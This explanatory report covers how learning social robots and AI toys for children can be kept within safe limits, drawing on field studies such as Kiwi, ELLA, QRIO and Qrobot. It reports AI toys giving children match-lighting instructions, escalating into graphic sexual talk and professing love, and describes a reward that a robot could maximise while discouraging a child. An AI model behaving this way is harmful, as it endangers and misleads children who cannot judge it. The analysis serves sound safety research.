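# Keeping a learning robot's behaviour bounded during weeks with children

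## What a learning robot is and what it means to bound its behaviour

Social robots communicate with people through speech, movement and facial expression. Researchers have put them in homes and schools to teach children arithmetic, tell them stories or help them practise conversation, and companies sell simpler ones as toys. Some of these robots learn from their interactions with a particular child and change their behaviour over several weeks, with no engineer in the room. Bounding such a robot's behaviour means keeping it within limits that somebody has set, even though nobody knows in advance exactly what the robot will learn.

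### A robot that learns how hard to make a game

Kiwi is a useful case because the part of it that learns is small enough to describe almost completely. It is an owl-like tabletop robot, about 30 cm tall, with a touchscreen for number games. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) reports on placing it in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for 41 days on average. Families switched the robot on and off as they liked. Its program chose each game at random and had to learn how hard to make it for each child.

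Kiwi used reinforcement learning, in which the state is the situation the robot has to act in. For Kiwi's difficulty setting, the state was only which of ten games came next, and did not include the child's mood, the time of day or the previous day's session. The action was one of five difficulty levels. The policy is the rule, learned or written, that the robot uses to pick its next action from what it senses and remembers. The reward is the number the robot learns to maximize. Kiwi's reward was the difficulty level if the child made five or fewer mistakes and minus the level if the child made more, so a game at level 4 gave a reward of either +4 or −4.

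Kiwi kept an estimate of the expected reward for each of the 50 combinations of ten games and five levels. After every game, it revised the estimate for the combination it had just used. Over time, the policy comes to favour the level with the highest estimate for each game.

The robot can only guess at the effect of a level it never tries, though, so it must sometimes explore, which means trying an action whose result is uncertain. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) describe a common method, which is to take the action that looks best so far most of the time and a random one with some small probability. They also warn that learning from live people takes long enough to tire them. Exploration also uses up the children's time. Kiwi needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before its choice of difficulty began to settle. Among the seven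 children with usable video, those who ended up at the lower levels had paid less attention, and Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that the early run of games that were too hard had put them off. Seven children are too few to confirm this, and a child who finds arithmetic hard may attend less to it with any teacher.

Every child who took both the pre-test and the post-test improved in mathematics. But there was no control group, and children improved even where the learner had not settled, so the gains are weak evidence that the robot's learning helped.

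A separate learner in Kiwi chose among four kinds of hint, but the researchers limited its control with a hand-written rule. Whenever a child made more than five mistakes, the program gave a fifth response, "Let's try something else", and moved on. The learner could not choose this response itself.

### Three ways behaviour changes after delivery

Learning in the field, also called online learning, means that a robot changes its behaviour using data gathered after it has reached its users. Kiwi did this by rewriting its own parameters, the stored numbers that determine its choices. No engineer had inspected the table of estimates that Kiwi was using with a child on day 40. A robot can also behave differently in week four for other reasons, and it matters which reason applies.

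A robot can store information about a child without changing its policy. Clabaugh and colleagues contrast their study with an earlier month-long one by Scassellati and colleagues, in which a robot also adjusted difficulty to past performance, but used fixed thresholds chosen beforehand. Many talking toys on sale work in a related way. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from a campaign group, defines AI toys as chatbots embedded in plush animals, dolls and children's robots. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), such toys may remember past conversations and ask about a child's daily life. Even if the language model inside is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, it can give a different answer on Friday because Monday's conversation is now part of its input.

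The maker can also change the robot from a distance. FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, gave testers from the US consumer group PIRG detailed instructions for lighting a match. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy altered the toy after an internal audit. The toy also depended on OpenAI, which said it had suspended FoloToy as a developer, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Families who already owned the bear had no part in either decision.

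These routes can overlap in one machine. Qrobot, a penguin-shaped Chinese consumer robot, takes updates over the network and synchronises data between sessions through cloud services. Robots also often vary their behaviour without any lasting change. One that lowers its voice in a quiet room, for example, need not have learned anything. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish between *customisation*, where the user picks the settings, *adaptation*, where the robot reacts to its surroundings, and *personalisation*, where it builds a lasting model of one person.

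The distinction limits what we can conclude about learning robots from tests of talking toys. When Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for children, tested three such toys, it found 27% of responses unsuitable for children. The toys contained chatbots, some with memories, so the finding is a reason to worry about what a frozen model can say to a child. It doesn't measure what a robot like Kiwi does after a month of rewriting its own policy.

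### Limits on actions and limits on trajectories

A limit is a rule that the robot must never take a certain action or show a certain pattern of behaviour. The robot's behaviour is bounded if it stays within the stated limits however its policy changes.

Some limits, such as a top speed, a maximum force or a list of forbidden words, apply to one action at a time. Engineers can sometimes build these limits into the hardware, so that the robot cannot learn to exceed them. Pakkar, Clabaugh and colleagues (2020), in *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use for Children*, replaced the motors in Kiwi's original design with weaker ones, cutting the rated torque from 40 to 17 kg·cm.

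Other limits concern the trajectory, the whole sequence of situations and actions. "Never discourage a child day after day" is one, and Kiwi's reward shows why it needs separate treatment. If a child always manages level 3, the robot receives 3 points a game. If the same child fails one game in six at level 5, the average there is 5 × (5/6 − 1/6), or about 3.3, so the learner should come to choose level 5. The formula also gives a game with five mistakes the same reward as a perfect one. A child could therefore struggle through every game for a month while the robot earned close to its maximum reward. Each game would be acceptable on its own, and the program would be working as its designers wrote it.

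There is a formal version of all this. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, set it out for language models, borrowing the mathematics from robotics. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. What comes next depends on both, and on things outside the robot's control, which they write as $\xi_t$:

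$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

The designers define a safe set of states they are prepared to accept. An action is admissible if the next state is in the safe set for every possible value of $\xi_t$. If the robot starts in the safe set, every safe state has at least one admissible action, and a rule allows only admissible actions, then the robot never leaves the set. The idea is attractive for a robot that keeps learning because the rule does not depend on how the policy was produced.

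Suppose Kiwi must follow the limit that no child may end three sessions in a row on a failed game. This is a limit on a trajectory, but it becomes a limit on states once the state includes a count of consecutive sessions that ended on a failed game. The safe states are those where the count is 0, 1 or 2. At 0 or 1 the robot can offer any game, since the count can rise to at most 2. At 2 it can offer only activities the child can't fail, such as a story, from the first minute of the session, because a parent may switch the robot off at any point and make the current activity the last. If the designers gave it only games the child might fail, it has no admissible action at 2, and it could no longer guarantee the limit once the previous session ended on a failed game.

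Ramnauth and colleagues distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. Software that flags a bad reply after the toy has spoken only detects the violation; prevention requires a rule applied before the robot acts. They acknowledge that in practice nobody knows $f$ or the safe set exactly, and they claim no absolute guarantee for the Grounded Observer, the checking system they built along these lines. When a robot interacts with a child, $f$ includes how that child will react, and a program can't count discouragement the way it counts failed games.

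### What children add, and what weeks add

An adult who dislikes what a robot is doing can complain, return it or ignore it, but a child depends on someone else for most of that. Children cannot give legal consent, so researchers ask the guardians for consent and the child for assent, a simpler agreement in words the child can follow. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, a trial of Qrobot with 40 autistic children aged five to nine, checked at every assessment whether the child still seemed willing to go on, which nobody does for a toy bought in a shop.

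Children are also poor reporters of faults. In the Qrobot trial, 28 of the 40 children needed an adult to read the anxiety questionnaire aloud at the start. Those who kept the robot rated its usability at 98 out of 100, which may mean that it was very pleasant to use or that young children give top marks to things they like. One boy in the study by Pakkar and colleagues objected clearly, saying "No Kiwi", but his parents still had to work out that the moving, talking robot frightened him and the games did not. They covered the robot with a towel for a couple of weeks and eventually asked the researchers to take it away early.

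Children may also believe what the robot says. Kiwi's script cast it as a space explorer who needed the child's help to get home. One girl told the researchers that Kiwi was her friend and that she thought Kiwi liked her too. Education Week reports that talking toys may tell children they "love" them. A four-year-old has little way to check such a claim.

When a robot stays in a home for weeks, no engineer is in the room with it. In *ELLA* (2026), two researchers delivered a storytelling robot to each of ten children's homes, set it up, and collected it eight days later, while parents kept a diary in between. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) lists what a robot must manage under such conditions, including recovering from its own hardware and software failures and preserving data between sessions. Antony, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing M*, note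 that long-term research robots rarely support remote maintenance, so someone has to visit to fix a fault. Their own tabletop robot logs its sessions and lets researchers monitor its use remotely. Kiwi's designers instead kept its computer off the internet for safety, which prevented both network attacks and remote supervision.

Andriella and colleagues argue that the risks of short encounters are usually easier to reverse, while those of long ones can accumulate or become entrenched, for instance when a robot keeps acting on a profile of a child who has since changed. The robot's behaviour can also drift in ways that are hard to foresee, moving gradually away from what engineers tested without any single step that looks like a fault.

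The Qrobot trial shows most clearly how effects can build up in the child. All the families already had the robot, and half of them, chosen at random, put it away for eight weeks. Anxiety scores fell from 37.8 to 32.6 among children who kept the robot and barely changed among the others. But social motivation, the drive to seek out and enjoy other people's company, fell from 35.1 to 30.2 among those who kept it and rose from 32.8 to 41.2 among those who didn't. Guardians filled in both questionnaires knowing which group they were in, and many families without the robot had started reading or playing outdoors together more, so its absence may not be the whole cause. Still, scores on a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes, which the children took themselves, changed in the same direction as social motivation. Qrobot is a commercial product with network updates, and the trial gives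 no evidence that it retrained itself, so these results concern weeks of exposure, not learning in the field. They do show a possible harm that no limit on single actions would catch, because each story or quiz is harmless on its own.

### Five views on how to set the bounds

The simplest proposal is to stop the learning before delivery and give the child a robot with a tested policy that no longer changes. A less strict proposal lets the robot keep learning, but only to choose from a fixed set of actions that people wrote, reviewed and approved beforehand. Under supervised autonomy, the robot proposes actions while it learns, and an adult can accept, correct or cancel them. Another proposal is to add a runtime check, also called a shield or safety filter, which is a separate component that inspects each proposed action and can block or replace it before the robot carries it out. The last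 view is that such robots should not reach children until somebody has a sound basis for approving them.

These views differ on two questions. The first is whether harm to a child can be stated as a limit. A runtime check can enforce only what someone has written down, and a list of approved actions protects a child only if reviewers can recognise a harmful action before any child encounters it. A supervising adult needs no definition of harm, but must be watching and notice it. The second question is whether weeks of observation can show that a limit holds. If so, a maker could get a learning robot approved by testing it for long enough. Otherwise, freezing the policy at least gives testers a fixed version to test, although the child using the robot will keep changing.

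## Why behaviour learned in the field is hard to predict

Engineers can know a robot's learning rule exactly and still be unable to tell parents what the robot will do in week four. The rule turns data into behaviour, and the data will come from a child the engineers have never met, reacting to actions the robot has not yet chosen.

### Trying things on a real child

Exploration makes a robot less predictable by design. If a robot picks an action at random one time in ten and acts 50 times in a session, about five of those actions will not be based on what it has learned. Bad actions are harmless in a simulator, but a robot working with a child learns that an action was bad only after it has done harm.

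Engineers can remove some bad choices beforehand. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by four robotics researchers, describes a method called ATACOM that restricts a robot to movements within its physical limits and lets it explore freely among them. In simulated air hockey, robot arms learned to play with very few violations of their limits. The method suits limits on things the robot controls directly, such as the speed of its joints. When a limit also depends on something the robot does not control, the researchers can keep individual steps within the limit to some extent, but cannot guarantee this for the whole trajectory. They compare this to a prey animal that dodges every predator and still ends up surrounded. A robot working with children also faces this difficulty, because it has no direct control over their reactions.

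Exploration also makes the result depend on luck. Suppose a robot tries its first joke on an evening when the child is tired, and the child turns away. The robot lowers its estimate of how well jokes work, so it seldom tells another and seldom gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. An identical robot with an identical child might try the joke on a better evening and go on joking for a month.

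### Few data, and noisy ones

A robot collects very little data in a home. During the eight days that the storytelling robot ELLA spent with each family, a child took part in an average of 13.9 stories (range 4 to 30) and used the robot for about 1.4 hours in total. If a robot learned one thing from each story, it would learn about 14 things on average in that time.

Many of those lessons would have been misleading. Parents gave lack of time as the main reason for missed sessions, so a day without a story is weak evidence of whether the child liked the last one. One boy said that he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me". He had asked for another story and not got one, probably because of a speech-recognition error, judging by the logs in *ELLA*. A learning robot might have treated his later lack of enthusiasm as a reaction to whatever it tried next.

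Fourteen lessons are too few to reliably detect a modest difference between two activities. If one activity pleases a child 60% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart takes nearly 400 trials of each by the usual statistical standards. At ELLA's average of just under two stories a day, with each story counting as one trial of one activity, that would take well over a year, or more than two years if the robot could use stories from only every other day.

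Designers can try to explain some of the noise by giving the robot more information, but this leaves less data for each estimate. If Kiwi's designers had added the child's mood to the state, with three possible moods, the robot would have had to learn 150 estimates instead of 50 from the same games. Because the state did not include mood, Kiwi treated the effects of a bad mood as signs that the level was too hard.

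*Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (2026) argues that collecting more data of the same kind may not help robots such as Haru, which keeps children company during cancer treatment at a hospital in Seville and screens them for anxiety. It proposes that the robot record the child's state, its own action, the child's reaction and the reason it chose that action. The reason matters because a robot that mostly tells stories to children who are already calm will collect data in which stories seem to calm children.

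### The child in week four

Even a robot with plenty of clean data would be learning about a child who keeps changing. One common change is the novelty effect, in which people take an interest in a robot because it is new and become less interested as they get used to it. A policy that fits the first week may therefore stop fitting once the child's excitement fades.

Two copies of Robovie, a humanoid robot, spent two weeks in the corridor of a Japanese elementary school, and most of the children lost interest after the first week. *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007) describes a version designed to hold children's interest for longer. It identified children by radio tag and called them by name, adapted its behaviour to each child, and confided personal matters to those who had interacted with it for a long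 time. Many of the children kept interacting with it for the full two months. Because Robovie did all of these things together, the result cannot show how much the adaptation contributed.

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, followed a smaller group more closely. They put QRIO, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot, in a California classroom of about a dozen toddlers for 45 sessions over five months. An operator sent it a brief instruction about every two minutes, and the researchers reprogrammed it by hand between phases. The study is therefore evidence about how children change, not about how a robot that retrains itself behaves.

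Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched 15 of the sessions on video and turned a dial to rate the quality of the interaction. The ratings rose steadily over the first 27 sessions. They then dropped sharply during 15 sessions in which the researchers made QRIO predictable, at first by having it dance to the same song 20 times in a row. The researchers restored QRIO's full range of behaviour for the last three sessions, and the ratings recovered. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) says that children's interest decreased over time in this study, but the original paper reports a decline only in the repetitive phase. The toddlers seem to have tired of the repetition more than of the robot, although one classroom and three final sessions are weak evidence.

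A learning robot would have faced two difficulties. The students' ratings agreed best when the researchers smoothed them over about five minutes. A robot can act dozens of times in five minutes, so it would struggle to work out which action had improved the play. During the repeated dances, the ratings fell substantially within about four minutes, so the children's reaction to the first dance was a poor guide to their reaction to the tenth.

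The children's reactions also changed for reasons QRIO could not have sensed. Early in the study, some cried when it fell over. The researchers advised the teachers to tell the children not to worry, but the teachers taught them to be careful with the robot instead, because they didn't want children to learn that pushing each other over was acceptable. A month into the study, the children seldom cried when QRIO fell, and they helped it stand up. If a robot had learned in the first week how toddlers react to a fall, the teachers' decision would have made its predictions wrong by the fifth.

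Children's interest in a robot doesn't always fade, so a fixed formula that corrects for fading novelty won't always hold. Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova (2021), in *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy*, worked with 11 autistic children, some of whom also had ADHD, and found them more engaged in sessions with familiar activities than with unfamiliar ones. They also describe a Dutch study in which children's engagement with a therapy robot did not change over 20 sessions. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a family whose pattern was fairly typical used its robot less as the novelty wore off, but kept up the core activities better than extras such as jokes and dances. Children also invent uses that nobody has tested, as Rixen, Gerling and Bruno (2026) observed during the four-month stay described in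 *Long-Term Integration of a Robot in an Inclusive Daycare*.

A robot that adapts to one child needs to know how that child's interest will change, and group averages don't predict this well. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), a study of a robot in a public café, notes that most field studies look at isolated encounters or pool many users, and few follow the same people through repeated encounters.

### Quick or steady

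Faster learning can help the robot keep up with a changing child, but it also makes the robot more sensitive to noise. In the two-activity example, activity A pleases the child 60% of the time and activity B 50%, until the child tires of A and its rate falls to 30%. The robot should then switch to B.

One simple learner keeps an estimate $Q$ for each activity. After every trial it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result $r$, which is 1 if the child was pleased and 0 if not:

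$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

If the estimate for A stood at 0.6 when the child's taste changed, then after $n$ more trials of A it will be, on average,

$$0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9^n$$

This is 0.52 after three trials and just under 0.50 after four, so the robot needs only about four trials, on average, to rank A below B.

The same quickness causes trouble before anything has changed. While A still pleases the child 60% of the time, single successes and failures keep pushing the estimate up and down. Its standard deviation, the typical size of these random errors, is

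$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2-0.1} \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.11$$

The true difference between A and B is only 0.10. The estimate for B varies by about the same amount, so if the robot keeps trying both activities, B will look better than A roughly a quarter of the time. Parents would see the robot drop their child's favourite game for no apparent reason.

Another learner takes the plain average of everything it has seen. After 40 trials of A, its random error is smaller, about 0.08. But if 24 of those trials pleased the child, then after $n$ more trials at the new rate the average is

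$$\frac{24 + 0.3n}{40 + n}$$

and this falls below 0.5 only when $n$ is greater than 20. At ELLA's pace the robot would spend about twelve days offering an activity that now fails seven times in ten. The delay also grows with experience: after 400 earlier trials, the robot would need more than 200 new ones.

The designer can choose a step between these extremes, but reducing the random error lengthens the delay. Adding a rule that detects sudden changes doesn't remove this trade-off, because the rule has to work from the same few trials. If a child still enjoys A 60% of the time, even the rule "switch after four failures in a row" will switch away from A by mistake in nearly half of all runs of 40 trials.

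### How the robot changes its own data

In the example, B did not contribute to the child's boredom with A, but in a real home the robot's choices are among the things that change the child.

Tanaka and colleagues saw toddlers' behaviour change after a single sound was added to the robot QRIO. During the first ten sessions QRIO did not seem responsive to the toddlers. The operator tried having it wave at them, but the child had gone by the time its arm moved. From session 11 it giggled as soon as anyone touched its head. Children began to touch its head more often, something toddlers rarely do to each other, and this contact peaked around session 16 before declining.

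The researchers wrote the new behaviour, a giggle, themselves and could see its effects. Had QRIO been learning from its touch sensors, the giggle would have changed how the children behaved, which would have changed the data and therefore what QRIO did next. The researchers could not have predicted those data from a test with children who had never heard the giggle. Touch would have seemed a sensible signal to learn from, because a simple formula based on it matched the students' ratings almost as well as the students matched each other, but QRIO was not programmed to seek touch when that match was measured.

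Feedback of this kind can turn small accidents into lasting habits. If a child picks a dinosaur story twice, the robot offers more dinosaur stories. The child learns more about dinosaurs and picks them again. The robot's estimate for dinosaur stories grows more certain, while it gathers no evidence about the stories it has stopped offering. Kiwi could enter a less pleasant loop if hard games discouraged a child, the child then made more mistakes, and Kiwi treated those mistakes as evidence of the child's ability.

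The robot also records only what happens near it. One mother interviewed for *Beyond Usability* (2026), whose son had a robot at home, said that when guests came he went off to play with it instead of greeting them. There is no sign that this robot retrained itself. A robot that did, and that measured success by minutes of play, would have counted this as a success, with no record of the guests he hadn't greeted.

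### Losing behaviour that passed its tests

Kiwi's table was safe in one respect, because a new result for one game and level did not change the other 49 estimates. A robot that learns from camera images and speech meets far too many situations for a table, so designers use a neural network, in which the same parameters produce the response to every situation. Sharing parameters lets the robot apply a lesson from one situation to another, but it also means that training on new data can damage unrelated responses. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

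Researchers disagree about how badly modern robots forget. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reported that these models resist forgetting. Two months later, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reported severe forgetting when researchers trained such models on one set of real-world demonstrations after another with no special precautions. It argued that earlier evaluations made the models look more robust than they are, and it reported much better results from replaying old examples during new training.

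Both papers are about whether a robot can still do its old tasks. For a child's robot, it matters more whether the robot still avoids what it used to avoid. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve through their own experience, warns that keeping old skills does not guarantee that a robot will keep avoiding those things.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested safe-learning methods on simulated robots. In one experiment, a robot arm had to do a series of jobs, such as working a tap or pressing a button, without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but when the job switched from the tap to the button, an arm trained with a standard method broke the rule much more often until it had learned the new job. The same thing happened when the button job returned.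 Another arm was trained with a penalty for tipping the mug and a second penalty for changing parameters that had mattered earlier. It kept to the rule far better, but succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the first arm.

The loss can also be hard to detect. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained a program to cross a small grid representing a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained it on a second lake with the holes in other places. It crossed the second lake every time, so a test on its current task would have shown no problem. Back on the first lake, it still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where a wrong move was possible, but only 10% of runs were safe from start to finish, compared with 100% before. This can happen because a wrong move in a single square on the usual route is enough to make nearly every run unsafe. The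 program's input told it which lake it was on, which is information a home robot might not have. When retraining included a penalty on changing important parameters, 60% of runs on the first lake were safe.

Anisimov and colleagues' own method kept safety on the first lake at 100% by working out beforehand how much each parameter could change without making any move there unsafe. That guarantee requires a finite list of situations and a label for every unsafe action. It also holds only if the program always takes the action it rates highest, so it doesn't cover a robot that is still exploring.

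These experiments involved no children and were easier than a home in two respects. Coursey and colleagues told their learners when the task had changed, but nobody tells a robot when a child has become bored with it. They also allowed some safety violations as long as the expected total stayed low, whereas a limit such as "never frighten the child" allows none.

Language models can also lose safe behaviour through later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) builds on earlier findings that further training on a general collection of instructions can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. This concern applies to any talking robot whose language model keeps training after delivery or whose maker retrains it remotely, but not to a toy with a frozen model.

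### What a test before delivery covers

Testing a learning robot before delivery covers only the policy it has that day. Over 100 games Kiwi could have gone through 100 slightly different policies, and the test would have covered only the first. Many more policies were possible, because ten games with five levels each allow $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, ways to assign a favourite level to each game, and Kiwi is about as simple as a learning robot gets. Testers could have checked all 50 combinations of game and level, but not every order in which a child might meet them over 41 days.

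Designers could test the learning rule itself by running it many times with simulated children and looking at the range of policies it produces. This would catch some faults, such as a reward that pushes every child towards the hardest level. To catch subtler faults, the simulated children would have to tire, sulk and make friends as real ones do, and the field studies give designers little information for simulating this. A pilot with real families provides real reactions, but each robot learns from its own child, and the next family's robot will learn something else.

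Testing the robot again after it has learned for a while helps, but it can miss faults that have not yet had a chance to appear. In a second grid world, where the program had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, Anisimov and colleagues found that every run on the original task was still safe after retraining. On average, though, the program now chose wrongly in 7% of the situations where a wrong choice was possible, and the runs did not show this because its routes never led it into those situations.

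A child can easily create a situation that the testers never covered, and giving the robot to a different child can do the same. Zhao and McEwen went back to 19 families who had taken a reading robot for a preschooler in 2021. Four years later the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had it, and some had found new uses for it or passed it on. If such a robot had kept learning during those years, its next child would start with a policy adapted to a different child.

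## The case for no learning after deployment

If a test before delivery covers only the policy a robot has that day, one remedy is to keep that policy unchanged for as long as the child has the robot. Engineers may use as much machine learning as they like before delivery, and people review any later change before release.

### Testing the policy that the child will meet

Suppose engineers test a robot in 500 awkward conversations in May and a family switches it on in July. If the policy is frozen, the May results still describe the robot. Kiwi, the number-game robot, learned during use, so its test results would have started to go out of date in the first session.

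Freezing also lets engineers combine evidence from different homes. If fifty families have the same frozen robot, they are all using one policy, so a fault found in one home is present in all of them, and one correction fixes it everywhere. If the robots keep learning, a fault may exist in only one home, and engineers learn little about the other robots by fixing it. The drawback of freezing is that a flaw the testers missed reaches every child at once.

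Faults are also easier to reproduce in a robot that doesn't learn after deployment. If a parent reports that the robot told a child off for a correct answer, the engineer needs the program and a record of what the robot sensed. If the robot were still learning, the engineer would also need a copy of its parameters from the moment of the fault. The tabletop robot built by Antony and colleagues records sensor data, system events and the state of the interaction on one timeline. Its simulator accepts the same commands as the real robot, so researchers can test a correction before any child encounters it.

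Developers can seldom reproduce a language model's answer exactly, because such models usually generate their words partly at random. For WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, a producer asked a talking toy rabbit, the Alilo Smart Bunny, where the matches were in the house, and it replied that it was there to help with stories and learning. When a reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, it answered that matches are usually in a kitchen drawer near the stove. Chance, the wording, the earlier conversation or an update from the maker could each explain the difference. A developer with a frozen model and full logs could ask the same question a thousand times, count the bad answers, and repeat the test after a correction.

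The development of the storytelling robot *ELLA* shows how people can correct a robot between one family and the next. Before leaving the robot with anyone, its researchers took successive versions to 12 workshops in family homes. In the first three, ELLA took about ten seconds to answer, children talked over it, and several were uneasy with it or called it "scary". The researchers rebuilt its turn-taking and gave it brighter colours and a plush exterior. In later workshops, children lost track of 350-word stories that taught three words each, so the researchers cut the stories to about 200 words and one new word. Ten children then kept the corrected version for eight days, although eight of them had already met earlier versions in the workshops. A robot learning in the field would have had to discover these problems with the children it was living with, and no reward signal would have led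 it to change its exterior.

### Adapting by fixed rules

A frozen policy can still treat children differently. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (*Improving social skills in children with ASD*, 2018) put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to 12 for a month. The robot was an early prototype of Jibo, a tabletop machine about 30 cm tall with animated eyes. Every day it told a story and then led the child and a caregiver through three touchscreen games, such as guessing how a character felt or describing a rocket so that the other player could rebuild it.

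The researchers wrote the robot's stories, encouragement and movements in advance. Four of the six games had several levels of difficulty, and the robot moved between them by a rule that never changed. If $L$ is the current level and $s$ the share of correct answers, the next level is

$$L_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} L+1 & \text{if } s > 0.75 \\ L-1 & \text{if } s < 0.25 \\ L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

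within the lowest and highest levels of the game. Anyone who knows today's level and score can work out the next level without having met the child.

Testers can also find the rule's weaknesses by reading it. A child who gets 30% of the answers right will stay at the same level and could go on getting seven in ten wrong every day for a month. Kiwi's reward allowed the same kind of discouraging trajectory. Freezing does not prevent this, but a reviewer can spot the problem before delivery and raise the lower threshold for every family.

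The robots ran for 127 hours without an experimenter present. Children played for an average of 27 minutes a day in their first five sessions and 25 in their last five, out of a possible 30, so their interest held up fairly well. The researchers also measured joint attention, the ability to follow and share another person's focus, during play with an adult, without the robot. Among the nine children with usable scores, the average was 16.9 a month before the robot came, 15.7 on the day it arrived, 20.9 on its last day and 18.2 a month later. The average a month after the robot left was not clearly different from the average on the day it arrived.

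The study used each child as their own comparison and had no separate control group, so practice at the test and an extra half hour a day with a caregiver could each explain part of the rise. It also didn't test a version of the robot that kept the difficulty constant. The study is good evidence that a robot can adapt for a month in family homes without learning, but weak evidence that the adaptation helped.

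### A frozen language model in ten homes

Scripts like these limit what a robot can talk about. ELLA's designers used language models to get more variety while keeping most of its words under review. Parents chose four words that their child did not yet know, such as "clumsy" or "sympathy", and themes the child liked, such as ponies or *Tom and Jerry*. GPT-5 then wrote a short story for each combination of word and theme. Each story had to include a conflict, a resolution, a simple definition of the word and at least three uses of it. In a second step, the model added three questions about whether the child liked the story, what happened in it, and how the word might apply to the child's own life.

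This produced 320 stories, and the researchers read every one, with its prepared questions, before the robots went into the homes. They could not review ELLA's replies to a child in advance, because a different language model, GPT-OSS 120B, composed them during the conversation and paired them with expressions and gestures from a fixed set. A third model, Llama Guard, screened the replies for unsafe content, and when it detected any, the system asked for a new reply.

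The breakdowns came in the live conversation. ELLA misheard requests for another story and sometimes implied that a correct answer was wrong. It interrupted children and missed their replies, especially in noisy rooms, and some parents moved it to a bedroom or hushed the siblings. When one girl called to ELLA to wait while she fetched a toy axolotl like the animal in the story, ELLA responded as if the girl were thinking about the vocabulary word. A screen for unsafe content would not have caught these failures, because nothing ELLA said was unsafe in itself.

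After using ELLA, children knew an average of 2.6 more of their four words, but the study had no comparison group. ELLA's split between leading and responding fairly represents what freezing offers with today's language models. People can review what the robot will say when it leads, but they can test only a sample of what it might say when it responds.

### Same parameters, different behaviour

The main objection to this view is that a frozen model doesn't freeze the robot's behaviour. A language model's reply $a_t$ depends on its parameters $\theta$, on what the child has just said, $x_t$, on the conversation so far, $h_t$, and on whatever the robot has stored from earlier days, $m_t$:

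$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t, h_t, m_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means the model draws the reply at random from a distribution. Freezing the model fixes $\theta$ but lets the other three vary.

Memory can have much the same effect as learning. According to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*, the maker of the Miko 3 robot designed it to recognise and remember a child's face and voice. That alone need not change the robot's behaviour much. But a robot might also store notes in plain language, and write "likes scary stories" after one evening when the child felt brave. If it reads that note at every bedtime, it will tell frightening stories night after night, even though none of its parameters have changed.

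The line between memory and learning depends partly on how an engineer describes the system. Kiwi's 50 estimates were stored numbers, so one could call Kiwi a fixed program with a small memory. The Jibo prototype used by Scassellati and colleagues had a memory too, since it stored each child's current level. The practical difference is how easily a tester can predict the robot's next action. For the Jibo prototype, the level and the latest score were enough to predict the next difficulty setting. For Kiwi, a tester would have needed all the estimates for the next game and would still have had to allow for random exploration. For a language model with free-text notes, a tester would have to consider anything a child might say. A ban on changing parameters would therefore rule out Kiwi but permit the language model, which is the least predictable of the three. Makers who want frozen behaviour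 also have to restrict the memory, for example by storing only choices from a short list that parents can read and erase.

Long conversations raise a similar problem within a single day. The consumer group PIRG tested FoloToy's bear Kumma and found that after testers raised a sexual topic once, the bear would go into increasingly graphic detail and add ideas they had not mentioned, according to *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story published by eNCA. Each reply became part of the input for the next, which is enough to produce this escalation without any retraining, and a test made of single questions could miss it.

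Designers can limit the length of conversations. The Jibo prototype ran one session a day of at most 30 minutes, and ELLA stopped after four stories and told the child that it was "dreaming up" new ones. These limits give a conversation less time to escalate, though it can still go wrong within half an hour.

### When the maker changes the model

A maker can also replace $\theta$ itself, and Kumma is the best-documented case among toys. The bear was running OpenAI's GPT-4o by default when it gave some of its worst replies, according to Futurism. After PIRG published its findings in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access and FoloToy withdrew the bear. About two weeks after PIRG's report, it was back on sale. FoloToy credited "a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules", as reported by Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*

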